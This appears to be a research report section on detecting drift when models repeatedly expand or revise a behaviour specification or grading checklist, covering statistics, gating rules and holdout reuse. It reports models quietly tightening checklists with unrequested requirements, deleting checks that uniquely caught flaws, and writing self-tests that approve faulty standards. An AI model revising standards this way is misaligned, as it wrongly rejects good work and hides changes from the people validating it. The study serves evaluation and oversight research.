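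Even a change within a type doesn't prove drift, because the type may be too broad. Suppose the specification leads to refusals for 10% of whereabouts requests from relatives and 60% of those from strangers. If round 1 has 80 requests from relatives and 20 from strangers, it will have 20 refusals (8 + 12). If round 2 has 30 from relatives and 70 from strangers, it will have 45 (3 + 42). Refusals more than double even though the rate for each group stays the same. The reviewers should check who is asking before they conclude that the specification has become stricter. If the mix of relatives and strangers has barely changed, drift is the more likely explanation, and it would be consistent with the project's loss of six acceptable anchors by round 2.

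Developers can avoid this ambiguity by keeping the situations fixed. They have the judge evaluate the same sample of new situations and responses twice, once with the specification from before the round and once with the one from after it. Any difference in the verdicts comes from the specification or from the judge's noise. This takes more computing but no human labels, and people need to read only the cases whose verdict changed. Some of those changes will be improvements, particularly where the older specification had no relevant rule and the judge had to guess.

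Rabanser and colleagues suggest a similar way to use people's time. They had a classifier pick out the items most typical of the new data, obtained correct labels for those, and checked whether the original model still handled them well. This usually took far fewer labels than checking the entire set, and it helped them recognise harmless shifts. For example, the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits differed significantly, partly because the sixes in one were rotated slightly, but the difference did not affect accuracy.

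### Comparing with the previous round and with the seeds

A comparison with the previous round can miss slow changes in the mix, just as it can miss slow losses of anchors. Suppose a longer expansion adds 500 examples per round, and in each round five percentage points move from contact details to whereabouts. After five rounds, the mix has gone from 50/30/20% to 25/30/45%. At each step, the index is at most 0.017 and the chi-squared result is not significant, but the index between the seeds and round 5 is 0.38.

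Once an expansion has added new types, comparing each round with the seeds alone will raise an alarm every time, so it can't show when something else went wrong. Comparing each round with the previous one can reveal a sudden change, such as the rise in refusals in round 2. The drift ratio for word lists combined the two methods by comparing each candidate with both the oldest and the newest entries.

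The seeds are a small reference set. If the invented project compares the types in round 3 with those of its 100 generation seeds, the change is not significant (*p* = 0.08), but it is significant if the project uses all 300 seeds (*p* = 0.003). The project can include the anchors in this comparison if it runs the test inside the sealed environment and releases only the result.

The seeds' verdict totals are a poor baseline for measuring shift. The project deliberately chose equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable seeds, so their share of refusals doesn't show how often a chatbot should refuse. The seeds' individual verdicts are a better reference, so the shift statistics can't replace the tests in which a judge applies the specification to each seed.

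### What embeddings can miss

An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, and reversing a verdict doesn't change the subject. If a project embeds only the situations, MMD can't detect a reversal at all. If it embeds the whole example, the verdict may be one word in a hundred, so reversing it may barely change the embedding. The same problem arises when a rule changes from "do not share an address without consent" to "do share an address without consent".

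*Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) found that tests on embeddings detected differences between sets of oncology notes about 83% of the time, with a false-alarm rate near 6%. But the paper warns that different texts can have the same embedding, so a test may miss a real difference. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the same data can give different test results in different representations.

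Zakharov and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about contradictions. They compared a language model's internal representations of a source text with those of its answer, to find answers that the source contradicted or did not support. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored between 0.54 and 0.78, depending on the model and dataset, and MMD did about as well or slightly worse in most cases. Both models were small and are now old, and these representations differ from text embeddings, but the results suggest that distance is a weak sign of contradiction.

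Developers can measure this weakness on their own data. They randomly split round 1 in half, then in one half either reverse the verdicts of one type or delete every "not", and run the test. If no alarm goes off, the test can't detect this kind of fault. For written rules, a word-by-word comparison of the old and new versions is much simpler and will show a missing "not".

### Choosing a statistic

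The statistics measure different things, so a project needs several of them. Running many tests every round produces more false alarms, which sequential tests can help control.

| Question | Statistic | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Has the mix of types changed by more than chance? | Chi-squared on the counts | Changes within a type |
| How large is the change in the mix? | Population stability index, or Jensen-Shannon distance if a type is new | Changes within a type |
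| Has a score, such as similarity to the nearest seed, changed? | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Anything the score doesn't measure |
| Has the content changed in a way that no category covers? | MMD on embeddings, with a permutation test | Reversed verdicts and small changes in wording |
| Which examples are typical of the new round? | Classifier two-sample test | Small differences, especially with few examples |
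| Do similar situations now get different verdicts? | Chi-squared on refusals within each type | Opposite changes within a type that cancel out |
| Does the specification now judge the same case differently? | Old and new specifications applied to the same cases | Errors that both specifications share |
| Do its verdicts still match people's? | The anchors | Situations unlike any anchor |

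## What such tests caught and missed in four rounds of rubric revision

Asgari and colleagues, who also compared hand-written and generated checks, ran the experiment closest to regression testing an expanding specification. They had three models revise yes/no checklists for up to four rounds, measured the results on labelled cases, and tested four gates (rules that accept or reject changes based on test results). Because the models revised checks rather than adding examples to a pool, some of the findings apply better than others to expanding a set of examples.

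### Twelve cloud systems with nine reports each

The main task again used security reports on 12 made-up cloud systems. For each system, Asgari and colleagues wrote an inventory with two planted problems and some minor points that a report could leave out. In one system, a folder of payroll files was open to anyone on the internet, and the system kept no log of who had read them. A correct report had to mention both problems.

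Each system had three correct reports and six flawed ones. Five of the flawed reports contained faults that a checklist's author could foresee, such as missing a planted problem or inventing one. The sixth, an unforeseen omission, didn't mention an extra weakness in the inventory given to the judge, such as access keys that nobody had changed for 400 days. The models that revised the checklists over the four rounds had no access to this extra weakness. The full set contained 36 correct and 72 flawed reports, including 12 unforeseen omissions.

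The revisions started from two checklists. A person wrote the first, which had six checks per system. It passed 97% of the correct reports and caught all 60 foreseeable flaws but none of the 12 omissions.

The other, the label-taught checklist, began as a generated draft that failed nearly every correct report. Claude Opus 5.5 revised it once after receiving 36 reports from four of the systems, each with a pass or fail label and the judge's answers. Opus dropped the requirement that reports recommend fixes and added an open question about whether the report mentions every other real weakness in the inventory. This checklist passed 83% of the correct reports and caught all 72 flawed ones.

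Next, models revised both checklists for four rounds without labels. Their instructions were to look for ambiguity, gaps, checks that another judge might misread, and flaws that no check would catch. Claude Opus 5.5 did this twice, and Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 once each. Opus also did two constrained runs. In one, it had to keep the number of checks the same, and in the other, it could only delete and merge them. Sonnet graded all 108 reports after rounds 2 and 4, and a report passed only if it satisfied every check.

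### Stricter from one start, laxer from the other

The table shows the results after round 4.

| Reviser | Correct reports passed, from the hand-written checklist | Unforeseen omissions caught, from the label-taught checklist |
|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 97% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 6% | 25% |
| Opus, second run | 11% | 8% |
| Sonnet | 64% | 25% |
| Haiku | 6% | 67% |
| Opus, same number of checks | 72% | 17% |
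| Opus, only deleting and merging | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written checklist became too strict because the models added requirements. Across the 12 systems, the number of checks that required advice on fixing problems rose from 1 to 13 in both free Opus runs. For the system with the payroll files, Opus ended with nine checks, three of which failed all three correct reports. One required a recommendation to close the folder, another a mention of missing logs on a second account, and the third a minor point about backups or locks.

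Each model removed or weakened the open question in the label-taught checklist. Opus deleted it for nearly every system and in one note called it "the vague completeness check". Sonnet replaced it with a list of expected items that could not catch anything else. For some systems, Haiku wrote into the question that there were no further weaknesses, so the judge should normally answer yes. In the payroll case, the question's example described the extra weakness in the longer inventory. Opus had not received that inventory and said the example hinted at weaknesses that didn't exist.

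Every run from the label-taught checklist still caught all 60 foreseeable flaws, so a test set containing only such flaws would have shown almost no change. The 12 omissions were enough to detect the largest losses (11 losses and no gains give *p* = 0.001 in the exact McNemar test) but too few to confirm Haiku's loss of four (*p* = 0.12).

Most of the loss came early. From the hand-written checklist, the two free Opus runs were down to 6% and 11% after round 2, and Haiku's was at 14%. This looks more like the attractors that Perez and colleagues found than a steady loss per round, with each model moving quickly to its own version of a good report and staying there. A project that waited for a trend over several rounds would have noticed the drift too late.

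Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment for two rounds on two human-labelled datasets from other researchers. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, labelled as consistent or inconsistent with them. RAGTruth contains answers and news summaries, labelled by whether they include unsupported claims. In both cases, Opus first learned from a set of labelled items and then revised the checklist freely. On other items, the share of good SummEdits summaries that passed fell from 78% to 55% after one round and was 59% after two. For good RAGTruth responses, it fell from 71% to 46% and was then 48%. The annotators had accepted small slips in minor details, and Opus had learned from their labels to allow them, but in its first free revision it made them grounds for failure again.

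### Tests that a model writes for itself

Before running these revisions, Asgari and colleagues tried to repair the generated draft checklist without human labels. A model wrote 72 test reports, each with the verdict it should receive. A judge then graded them with the checklist, and the model revised it wherever the judge's verdict differed from the intended one. The verdicts matched on 71 or 72 of the 72 reports in every round, yet after three rounds the checklist still failed 94% of the real correct reports. The model had included advice on fixing problems in the test reports that were supposed to pass, so those reports satisfied the checks that were wrong. The single revision based on 36 labelled reports raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to over 80%.

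Software researchers have found the same weakness in tests for code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for faulty programs. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them after the faulty code, and still only 25% when it wrote them from the task description alone.

Such tests can also make a fault harder to remove. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries and had a model write regression tests for the altered code. Depending on the library, 8–17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code, while 2.4–4.8% revealed it. Of the tests that enforced a fault, 83–91% still did so at the end of the project history studied.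 The high share is partly due to the procedure, which let the model revise each test until it passed on the code it had received, but many test-writing tools work this way.

More computation doesn't help if the answers still come from the same misunderstanding. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a small model to misread "at most *n*" as "fewer than *n*", then let it practise on tasks it had written. After three rounds, it gave the correct reading no more than 3% of the time when the answers came from running its own code, compared with 23–58% when they came from code by a version without the misreading.

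Model-driven revision can work if human judgements steer it. *GrowLoop* (2026), a paper on evaluating conversations, describes a system that started with 50 human examples and raised the score of its quality rubric from 65.4% to 86.6% over ten iterations without further labels. In the invented project, a model could likewise propose new test situations, but reviewers would have to supply the verdicts.

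### Credit and blame for each check

If a judge answers every check separately, developers can calculate which checks catch flaws and which reject good reports. Asgari and colleagues do this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it, treating each check as a player.

Imagine adding the checks to an empty checklist in random order. The verdict on a report changes from pass to fail as soon as the first check that it fails arrives. If the report fails *m* checks, each of them is equally likely to arrive first, so:

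share of each failed check = 1 ÷ *m*

Checks that the report satisfies get no share. A share in failing a flawed report counts as credit, and a share in failing a correct report counts as blame. A check has a unique catch if it is the only one that fails a flawed report. The paper illustrates this with four checks and five reports:

| Report | Label | Failed checks | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | A: 1 credit |
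| 2 | Flawed | A, B | A and B: ½ credit each |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D: ⅓ credit each |
| 4 | Correct | D | D: 1 blame |
| 5 | Correct | None | None |

Check A has 1.5 credits, B has 0.83, and C and D have 0.33 each. The credits add up to 3, the number of flawed reports caught, and the blame adds up to 1, the number of correct reports failed.

Deleting A would let report 1 pass, so A should stay. Deleting B or C alone would change no verdict. Deleting D would let report 4, which is correct, pass, and B and C would still catch report 3. But if B and C were already gone, only D would catch report 3. Developers therefore have to recalculate the shares after every change. They also can't assume that a check with no credit is useless, because the labelled reports may not contain the flaw it is meant to catch.

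Across all 12 runs, the models deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught and only two had contributed to a wrong rejection. The models therefore mostly removed checks that worked. The checks they added caused most of the wrong rejections. The 78 probably overstates the harm, because Asgari and colleagues matched old and new checks by wording. A check that a model had merged or heavily rewritten could count as deleted even if its replacement caught the same flaw.

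### Four gates

Asgari and colleagues then applied four gates to the revisions from rounds 2 and 4:

- **Regression gate.** It tests the whole revision on the 36 labelled reports from four systems. It accepts the revision only if at most one fewer correct report passes, at most one fewer flawed report fails, and no unforeseen omission gets through that the old checklist caught.
- **Origin gate.** It freezes every check that a person wrote or that came from labels, so models can't delete or rewrite it. It also blocks any new check that fails more than half of all reports on its system. It needs no labels during the revision.
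- **Credit gate.** It considers each change separately. It blocks the deletion of a check with a unique catch, the addition of a check with any blame, and any rewrite that fails another correct report or loses a unique catch.
- **Combined gate.** It applies the credit rules and also freezes checks by origin.

The credit gate used labels from the same system as the report under test. To prevent a report's own label from affecting its result, Asgari and colleagues left that report out when they calculated credit and blame.

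The table shows results on the eight systems the regression gate did not use. It leaves out the runs in which Opus could only delete and merge, because those needed no gate.

| Gate | Correct reports passed, from the hand-written checklist | Unforeseen omissions caught, from the label-taught checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95.8% | 100% |
| Regression | 95.8% in four runs, 70.8% in one | 100% |
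| Origin | 83.3% in Haiku's run | 100% |
| Credit | 83.3–100% | 25–50% |
| Combined | 91.7–95.8% | 100% |

The regression gate rejected every revision in nine of the ten runs. In the other run, Sonnet's round 2 revision of the hand-written checklist changed no verdict on the 36 labelled reports, so the gate accepted it. But on the eight other systems, the revised checklist passed only 17 of 24 correct reports, down from 23.

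A larger test set of the same kind might not have helped. Each system had three correct reports, so the six losses could all have come from two systems. If they did, four systems picked at random from the 12 would miss both 42% of the time, however many reports each system had. So for the invented project, anchors on many types of request offer more protection than many anchors on a few types. The problem also occurs outside security reports. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a paper on model judges, found that rubric edits that passed standard validation could reduce accuracy in other domains by up to 27.9%.

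The origin gate preserved the open question but allowed some harmful additions. When Haiku was the reviser, all the hand-written checks remained, but Haiku had added new ones that failed only a minority of reports. Later rules can override a standard even when its text is frozen.

The credit gate kept out most harmful additions, but it also kept out the open question. Each system had only one unforeseen omission, so leaving out the report that contained it removed the only evidence that the question was useful. Asgari and colleagues recommend at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw per system, which is a bare minimum because a few examples can show little about a rare flaw.

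The combined gate kept nine of the ten runs within five points of their starting quality. In the tenth, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%. Sonnet had reworded the open question so heavily that the matching program treated the new version as an additional check. This check failed one correct report per system, and leaving out that report hid the check's role in the drop.

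### Where the labelled cases had already taught the checklist

The regression gate helped on one human-labelled dataset, RAGTruth, but made no difference on the other, SummEdits. On RAGTruth, the damage was clear in the labelled items the gate used, so the gate rejected both free revisions and kept the pass rate for good responses at 71%. On SummEdits, only one fewer good summary in the gate's test set passed after the second round, so the gate accepted the revision. The final result on other summaries was 59%, the same as with no gate.

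In both cases, the gate tested revisions on the same items from which Opus had learned the standard. Asgari and colleagues suggest that this is why the gate missed the drift on SummEdits, which was concentrated outside those items. This is another reason not to test rounds on the seeds used for the expansion. Such a test can still work, as it did on RAGTruth, but nobody can know in advance whether it will.

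The combined gate also held RAGTruth at 71%, but on SummEdits it ended at 69%, about halfway between the start and the result with no gate. Many of the lessons from the SummEdits labels, such as permission for loose phrasing, were clauses inside longer checks, so freezing whole checks only partly protected them. A project that wants to freeze human decisions should therefore store each one as a separate rule or example.

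A gate that evaluates changes one at a time can also keep improvements. When Opus revised the RAGTruth checklist with a fixed number of checks, the credit gate accepted only the harmless rewrites. The share of good responses that passed rose from 71% to 86%, and the share of bad ones caught rose from 89% to 93%. The regression gate rejected the whole revision, so neither share improved.

### Freezing a standard in other projects

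Other systems use similar safeguards. In *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model revises the rubric that guides its own training, and a fixed program accepts or rejects each edit. When the model proposed rewriting a verification clause that already contained the requirement in question, the program rejected the edit because it dropped part of the protected content. *SkillCoach* (2026), which revises rubrics for AI agents, keeps the current version if a candidate gives credit for steps the agent did not complete or removes a critical step. Neither result shows how much drift would occur without the safeguard.

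Ding and Stevens (2026) give a before-and-after comparison from software in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*. They used language models to rewrite popular Python libraries as 44 single files that need no other packages. At first, reviewers received the changed code without a fixed specification and raised 19–34 points per file, including suggestions to change what the code was supposed to do. Following these suggestions sometimes improved internal test results but reduced compatibility with the original libraries by 5.5 percentage points.

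Ding and Stevens then froze each specification before coding began, and reviewers had to tie their comments to a clause in it or to code quality. Reviewers who thought the specification itself was wrong had to refer the question to the developer. The number of points fell to four or five per file, and compatibility no longer declined. The paper doesn't report how many files this comparison covers, and the project adopted other safeguards, such as limits on repair attempts, so the freeze may not account for all of the improvement.

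Their results also show that a held-out test can fail without any drift. For 33 of 40 files, human-written tests for the original libraries could not import the names they needed, because the specifications had never fixed them. One file passed all 67 such tests and another passed none of 13, though each met its own specification. An anchor can fail for the same reason if it depends on something the specification leaves open. Reviewers should therefore check whether round 0 settled that point before they call a failure drift.

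### From checklists to sets of examples

The clearest lesson for an expansion is that models can change a standard while trying to clarify it, and neither their explanations nor their own tests reliably reveal the change. The size of the effect is much less certain. The main task and its labels were synthetic, and every judge and reviser was a Claude model. When Asgari and colleagues regraded six checklist versions with Haiku and Opus, the verdicts matched Sonnet's on about 99% of reports, but models from other companies might drift differently. Most results come from a single run. The gates were also applied to revisions from runs that had already drifted, whereas in practice each round would start from the version the gate had accepted.

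Some of the advice doesn't fit an expansion. Asgari and colleagues recommend letting models delete and merge checks without supervision, but never add or tighten them. An expansion has to add things, even though additions are its riskiest changes.

The invented project can easily adopt freezing by origin. It would record where each example and rule came from and prevent models from editing anything that reviewers wrote or approved. This protects a seed's text and verdict, but a new rule could lead the judge to ignore the seed, so the project still needs its anchors.

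Credit and blame apply here only if a response has to satisfy every rule. The invented project could then use them to investigate the 12 acceptable anchors lost by round 3. Suppose six of these are in the half of the anchors whose failures developers may read. Four of the six fail only a new rule that requires written consent for every disclosure. The other two fail both that rule and a new rule that requires proof of identity. The consent rule gets 4 + 2 × ½ = 5 units of blame and the identity rule gets 1. Deleting the consent rule would recover four anchors, while deleting only the identity rule would recover none. The project can then test the repair on the unread half.

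The calculation doesn't work if some rules grant permission or make exceptions, because one failed rule no longer determines the verdict. The project would then have to remove one rule at a time and rerun the judge. For generated examples, which have no yes/no answers, it could remove small groups in the same way. With hundreds of new examples per round, that is practical only after a test has shown which type of request to investigate.

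## Keeping the held-out examples trustworthy after repeated use

Every decision to accept or reject a round leaks information about the anchors into the specification, even if no model or developer ever reads them. If the invented project regenerates a round until a version passes, it keeps a version that happens to suit these 200 cases, and this leak would not appear in the prompt logs.

If the alarm triggers at 16 failures, a version whose true agreement has fallen to 90% has a 14% chance of passing. If developers generate five such versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 53%, and with ten versions it is 78%.

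### How choosing the best version inflates its score

Scores are also likely to be too high when developers keep the highest-scoring version. Suppose they generate 20 versions of a round, each with a true agreement of 95% and independent errors on the 200 anchors. The standard error of each score is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 200), or 1.54 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will look about 2.9 points better than it is (1.87 × 1.54). An exact calculation gives 2.6 points, because the normal approximation slightly overstates how often a version gets nearly everything right.

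Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In this example it could hide more than half of a five-point fall. Running the judge more often doesn't remove it, because the luck comes from which cases the project happened to hold back.

Versions of the same round usually share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller. If the scores of the 20 versions have a correlation of 0.75, the best one's score is only about 1.4 points too high.

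In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how much selection alone can inflate a holdout score. They generated data with 10,000 random attributes and unrelated labels, and put 10,000 data points each into a training set and a holdout. They then picked attributes that correlated with the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It was right on over 63% of the holdout, although no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data.

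### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues limit what developers can learn from each test. Their reusable holdout, which they call Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold, such as four percentage points, and a budget of disagreements.
2. Score each new version on both the working data, which developers can read, and the holdout.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, report only the score on the working data.
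4. Otherwise, report the holdout score with random noise added, and subtract one from the budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With a large enough holdout, every answer is very likely to be close to the true score until the budget runs out, however developers use the earlier answers. In the experiment with random labels, the method prevented the false score of 63%.

The guarantee is useless for 200 anchors. By the paper's formula, 20 questions with a budget of one disagreement would require about 1.1 million holdout cases to keep every answer within ten points with 95% probability. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiment than the proof requires, so the method can work with fewer cases, but the guarantee then no longer applies.

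The invented project would also lack suitable working data, because the judge could copy the verdicts on the 100 generation seeds from the specification. The project could instead use the half of the anchors whose failures developers may read as working data, and keep the other half as the holdout. But at 95% agreement, scores on two random sets of 100 would differ by more than four points about one time in seven by chance.

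Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler algorithm for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many versions to climb a public leaderboard:

1. Score the new version on the holdout.
2. If it beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, report the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and record it as the best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

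Developers therefore can't exploit small fluctuations. A variant without a preset margin requires the new score to exceed the old one by at least one standard error of their difference on the same cases. If the invented project compared two specifications whose results differed on 14 anchors, the new one would need at least four more gains than losses.

The Ladder limits how far the reported best score can be from the true one. This worst-case error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of holdout cases and grows very slowly with the number of submissions. For 20 versions and 200 anchors, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees only that the reported score is within 53 points of the true one, even with the best choice of margin.

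The Ladder is also unsuitable for detecting drift, because it reports only improvements. In the invented project, it would have reported 95% after every round, including round 3, when agreement had fallen to 90%.

### Reporting only pass or fail

A better option for a small set of anchors is to tell developers only whether a round passed. Dwork and colleagues analyse this approach too. Before round 1, the developers have learned nothing, so the anchors can't have influenced that version. The answer for round 1 can lead to two different versions of round 2, and the next answer to four of round 3. The anchors can therefore have influenced the choice among at most seven versions in total. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, then gives a margin that covers all seven at once:

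margin = √(ln(2 × number of possible versions ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × number of anchors))

The table compares the methods for 200 anchors. The pass/fail figures assume that nothing else about the anchors reaches the developers.

| What developers learn | Margin guaranteed with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing before a single test | ±10 points |
| Pass or fail in three rounds | ±12 points |
| Pass or fail for 20 versions | ±21 points |
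| Ladder scores for 20 versions | ±53 points |
| Reusable holdout scores for 20 versions | None |

These worst-case margins are too wide to use as error bars, since the usual margin for a single score of 95% is only about three points. But they show that three pass/fail answers widen the margin only a little compared with a single test, whereas 20 widen it much more. Failure counts by type reveal more than a pass or fail, so the project should release them only when a round fails.

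Even pass/fail results become a problem if developers can retry without limit. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who deliberately sought changes that suited a test set of 100 cases. All 50 proposed changes made the model worse. When the approval gate treated every test as if it were the first, it approved at least one change in 75% of runs, and on average the approved models seemed to improve while they got worse. Stricter thresholds that accounted for the repeated tests kept the rate of such approvals at 10%. A project should therefore set a limit on retries in advance and count every rejected version as a use of the anchors.

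### How much reuse has distorted real tests

Large benchmarks have held up well. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes two studies by other researchers. One tested image-recognition models on new pictures after years of work on the ImageNet benchmark and found that the models ranked in much the same order as before. The other found that public leaderboards on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, predicted the rankings on private data well. Scores can be inflated without changing the rankings, but *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that the Kaggle study, which covered about 100 competitions, found little inflation.

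This is weak reassurance for 200 anchors, because machine-learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 items, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* points out. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse often does little harm partly because people who only check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder.

Results vary more when developers tune and select heavily. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that selection did some harm in about 40% of the tuning runs it examined. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated companies that privately test several models on a public chatbot ranking and publish only the best. Testing 20 variants added about 50 points to the best score, and a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one that submitted only one version.

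The closest evidence for a growing specification comes from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026). Hu and Tang had small Qwen models improve their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school math problems. In each of 20 generations, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of items. Hu and Tang then scored the results on 600 other items.

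With 16 items in the fixed set, the final instruction scored 13–20 points higher on that set than on the other items. The gap was 5–12 points with 64 items and 1–5 with 256. For the bank messages, the average measured gain with 16 items was 12.5 points, while true accuracy fell by 0.6. The project's 200 anchors are closer in number to the largest of these sets, and the project makes three decisions instead of choosing among 80 versions. Its scores should therefore be only slightly inflated if it doesn't keep regenerating rounds.

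A lucky score can also distort later decisions. If round 1 scores well partly by chance, an equally good round 2 will probably look worse. Hu and Tang call this lock-in and found patterns consistent with it, though they did not isolate the cause. This risk is another reason to compare each round with round 0, which nobody selected by its score on the anchors.

Hu and Tang tried several stricter acceptance rules, including a McNemar test, but none reliably led to better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher. With 16 items, the McNemar test rejected so many real improvements that it gave up 7–12 points of accuracy on the question task.

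*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder outcome with stronger models. A model revised an agent's written instructions for up to ten rounds, and scores on a reused validation set determined which revisions were kept. In 11 of 14 combinations of model and task, a revised version scored higher than the original in validation, and nine of those 11 also did better on separate test data. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-5.5 gained 5.7 points on mathematics problems in validation but lost 6.6 on the test. The validation scores for that task are all multiples of 1/35, so the validation gain was probably just two more problems solved out of 35.

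### A sealed reserve

The most direct protection is a second set of verified examples that nobody uses until the expansion is finished. Hu and Tang tested this with 64 items not used in selection. In loops with 16 selection items, the reported gain was typically off by 15.5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on the 64 unused items removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. The remaining error came from the small sample.

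In the hypothetical project, reviewers could verify another 100 cases before round 1 and keep them sealed until the final round is over. The judge would then apply both the round 0 specification and the final one to all 100. If the two specifications gave different results on ten cases, the estimated change would have a margin of error of about six points. A hundred cases would therefore be enough to detect a badly inflated score but too few to confirm a small gain.

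The reserve needs the same mix of types and difficulty as the anchors. Otherwise, a lower score may only mean that the new cases are harder. The project also has to choose its final specification before opening the reserve, because picking the best of several on the reserve would bring back the winner's curse. To compare a few finalists, the project can use a method from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The method fixes the list of candidates and repeatedly splits the reserve in two, using one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets and the other to score the result. The average score over the splits estimates how well the whole selection procedure works, so it may differ from the score of any one candidate.

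Once opened, the reserve is no longer a fresh test, but its cases can serve as anchors in a later expansion.

### Replacing some anchors and keeping others

In a longer expansion, a project can also replace some anchors every few rounds. The new cases played no part in earlier decisions, so results on them aren't inflated by choices that happened to suit the old anchors. Reviewers can also draw them from areas the specification has grown to cover. But replacing all the anchors at once makes it hard to tell whether a change in results comes from the specification or from the test.

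An overlap avoids this. Suppose a project retires 50 of its 200 anchors and adds 50 new ones without changing the specification. The judge gets 143 of the 150 remaining anchors right, 47 of the 50 retired ones and 44 of the 50 new ones. The score falls from 95% (190 of 200) to 93.5% (187 of 200) only because the new cases are harder. The project then has the judge apply the round 0 specification to the new cases too, so it can still count losses and gains from the same baseline. If later losses appear mostly among the new anchors, the drift may be confined to the areas those anchors were chosen to cover.

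Choosing anchors by their results would distort the comparison. Retiring anchors that fail raises the score even if the specification hasn't changed, while adding cases because the current specification fails them lowers it and makes round 0 look better by comparison. The project should instead retire the anchors that have been in use longest, or a random sample within each type, and have reviewers choose new cases without seeing the specification's verdicts.

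Lee and Kahng's system takes the opposite approach, deliberately adding cases that fail under the current instructions. They argue that fixed test sets are a holdover from a time when changing a model was slow and expensive, whereas developers can now revise a prompt in seconds. The five practitioners they interviewed described an endless cycle in which users kept raising unexpected cases. One had spent two months adjusting prompts before settling for the accuracy they had reached.

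A growing test set helps developers notice when old failures return. But developers also use each failure to write the next instruction, so a rising score mainly shows that they have repaired the failures they know about. A project can use the growing set for daily work and its anchors to measure drift.

### When an anchor may be wrong

A fixed anchor can preserve a mistake, and a correct verdict can become outdated. If a new law let people remove their details from public directories, for example, some responses that the invented project's reviewers accepted might become unacceptable. People's standards also shift as they work with a model's outputs, even when nothing outside has changed. Shankar and colleagues (2024), whom Lee and Kahng cite, call this criteria drift.

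The argument for never editing anchors is that corrections are likely to favour the specification. Reviewers mostly recheck anchors that failed, and after reading a plausible new rule they may decide that their original verdict was too strict or too lax. Changing those verdicts would make the test drift along with the specification.

Rechecking only the failures biases the agreement rate even if every correction is right. Suppose reviewers recheck the 20 anchors that failed in round 3 and find three wrong verdicts. Correcting them raises agreement from 90% to 91.5%. If the reviewers had also rechecked the 180 that passed and corrected four wrong verdicts there, agreement would have fallen to 89.5%.

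On the other hand, a project that never corrects an anchor will keep penalising rounds that get the case right. If developers respond to the failure, they may even change a good rule to match a bad verdict. Forbidding all edits is therefore reasonable while a round is under test, but not for the whole life of a specification. Between rounds, the project can revise anchors by a fixed procedure:

1. **Record the result.** Save the round's score on the existing anchors before anyone proposes a change.
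2. **Verify independently.** Give the disputed anchor to at least two reviewers who did not judge it before. Mix it with passing anchors of the same type, and don't reveal the old verdicts or which anchors failed.
3. **Give a reason.** Write down whether the old verdict was a mistake, the law or policy has changed, or reviewers have adopted a new standard. In the last two cases, check every other seed and rule to which the change applies.
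4. **Create a new version.** Save the revised anchors as a new file with its own number and checksum, and keep the old file.
5. **Rescore every earlier round.** Start with round 0, and report the results on both versions. If only verdicts have changed, the project can reuse the judge's stored answers and needs no new model calls.

Rescoring matters because a single edit can reverse a decision. In round 3, the project lost 12 anchors and gained two, so *p* was 0.013, below the overall alarm's threshold of 0.017. Suppose reviewers decide that one of the 12 was unacceptable all along. Round 0 was then wrong about it and round 3 is right, so the loss becomes a gain. With 11 losses and three gains, *p* is 0.057, and the alarm no longer goes off.

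The evidence among the acceptable anchors remains strong, with 11 losses, no gains and a *p* of 0.001. A report that gave only the new total would leave out both this evidence and the fact that the result depended on one revised verdict.

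## Deciding when to stop expanding

There are three good reasons to stop an expansion: the specification no longer matches people's verdicts closely enough, new rounds add nothing useful, and the anchors can no longer be used to tell a good round from a bad one. If the specification has drifted, the project needs to go back to an earlier version. If new rounds have only stopped adding anything useful, the project can keep what it has. If the anchors no longer work, the project needs new ones before another round can be judged.

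Developers should write a rule for each case before round 1, because a team that has just spent weeks on a round will easily find reasons to overlook a bad result. The invented project writes these:

1. Stop if the results on the anchors can't rule out a fall in agreement of more than five percentage points since round 0. The five points are the project's tolerance, the amount of change it has declared acceptable.
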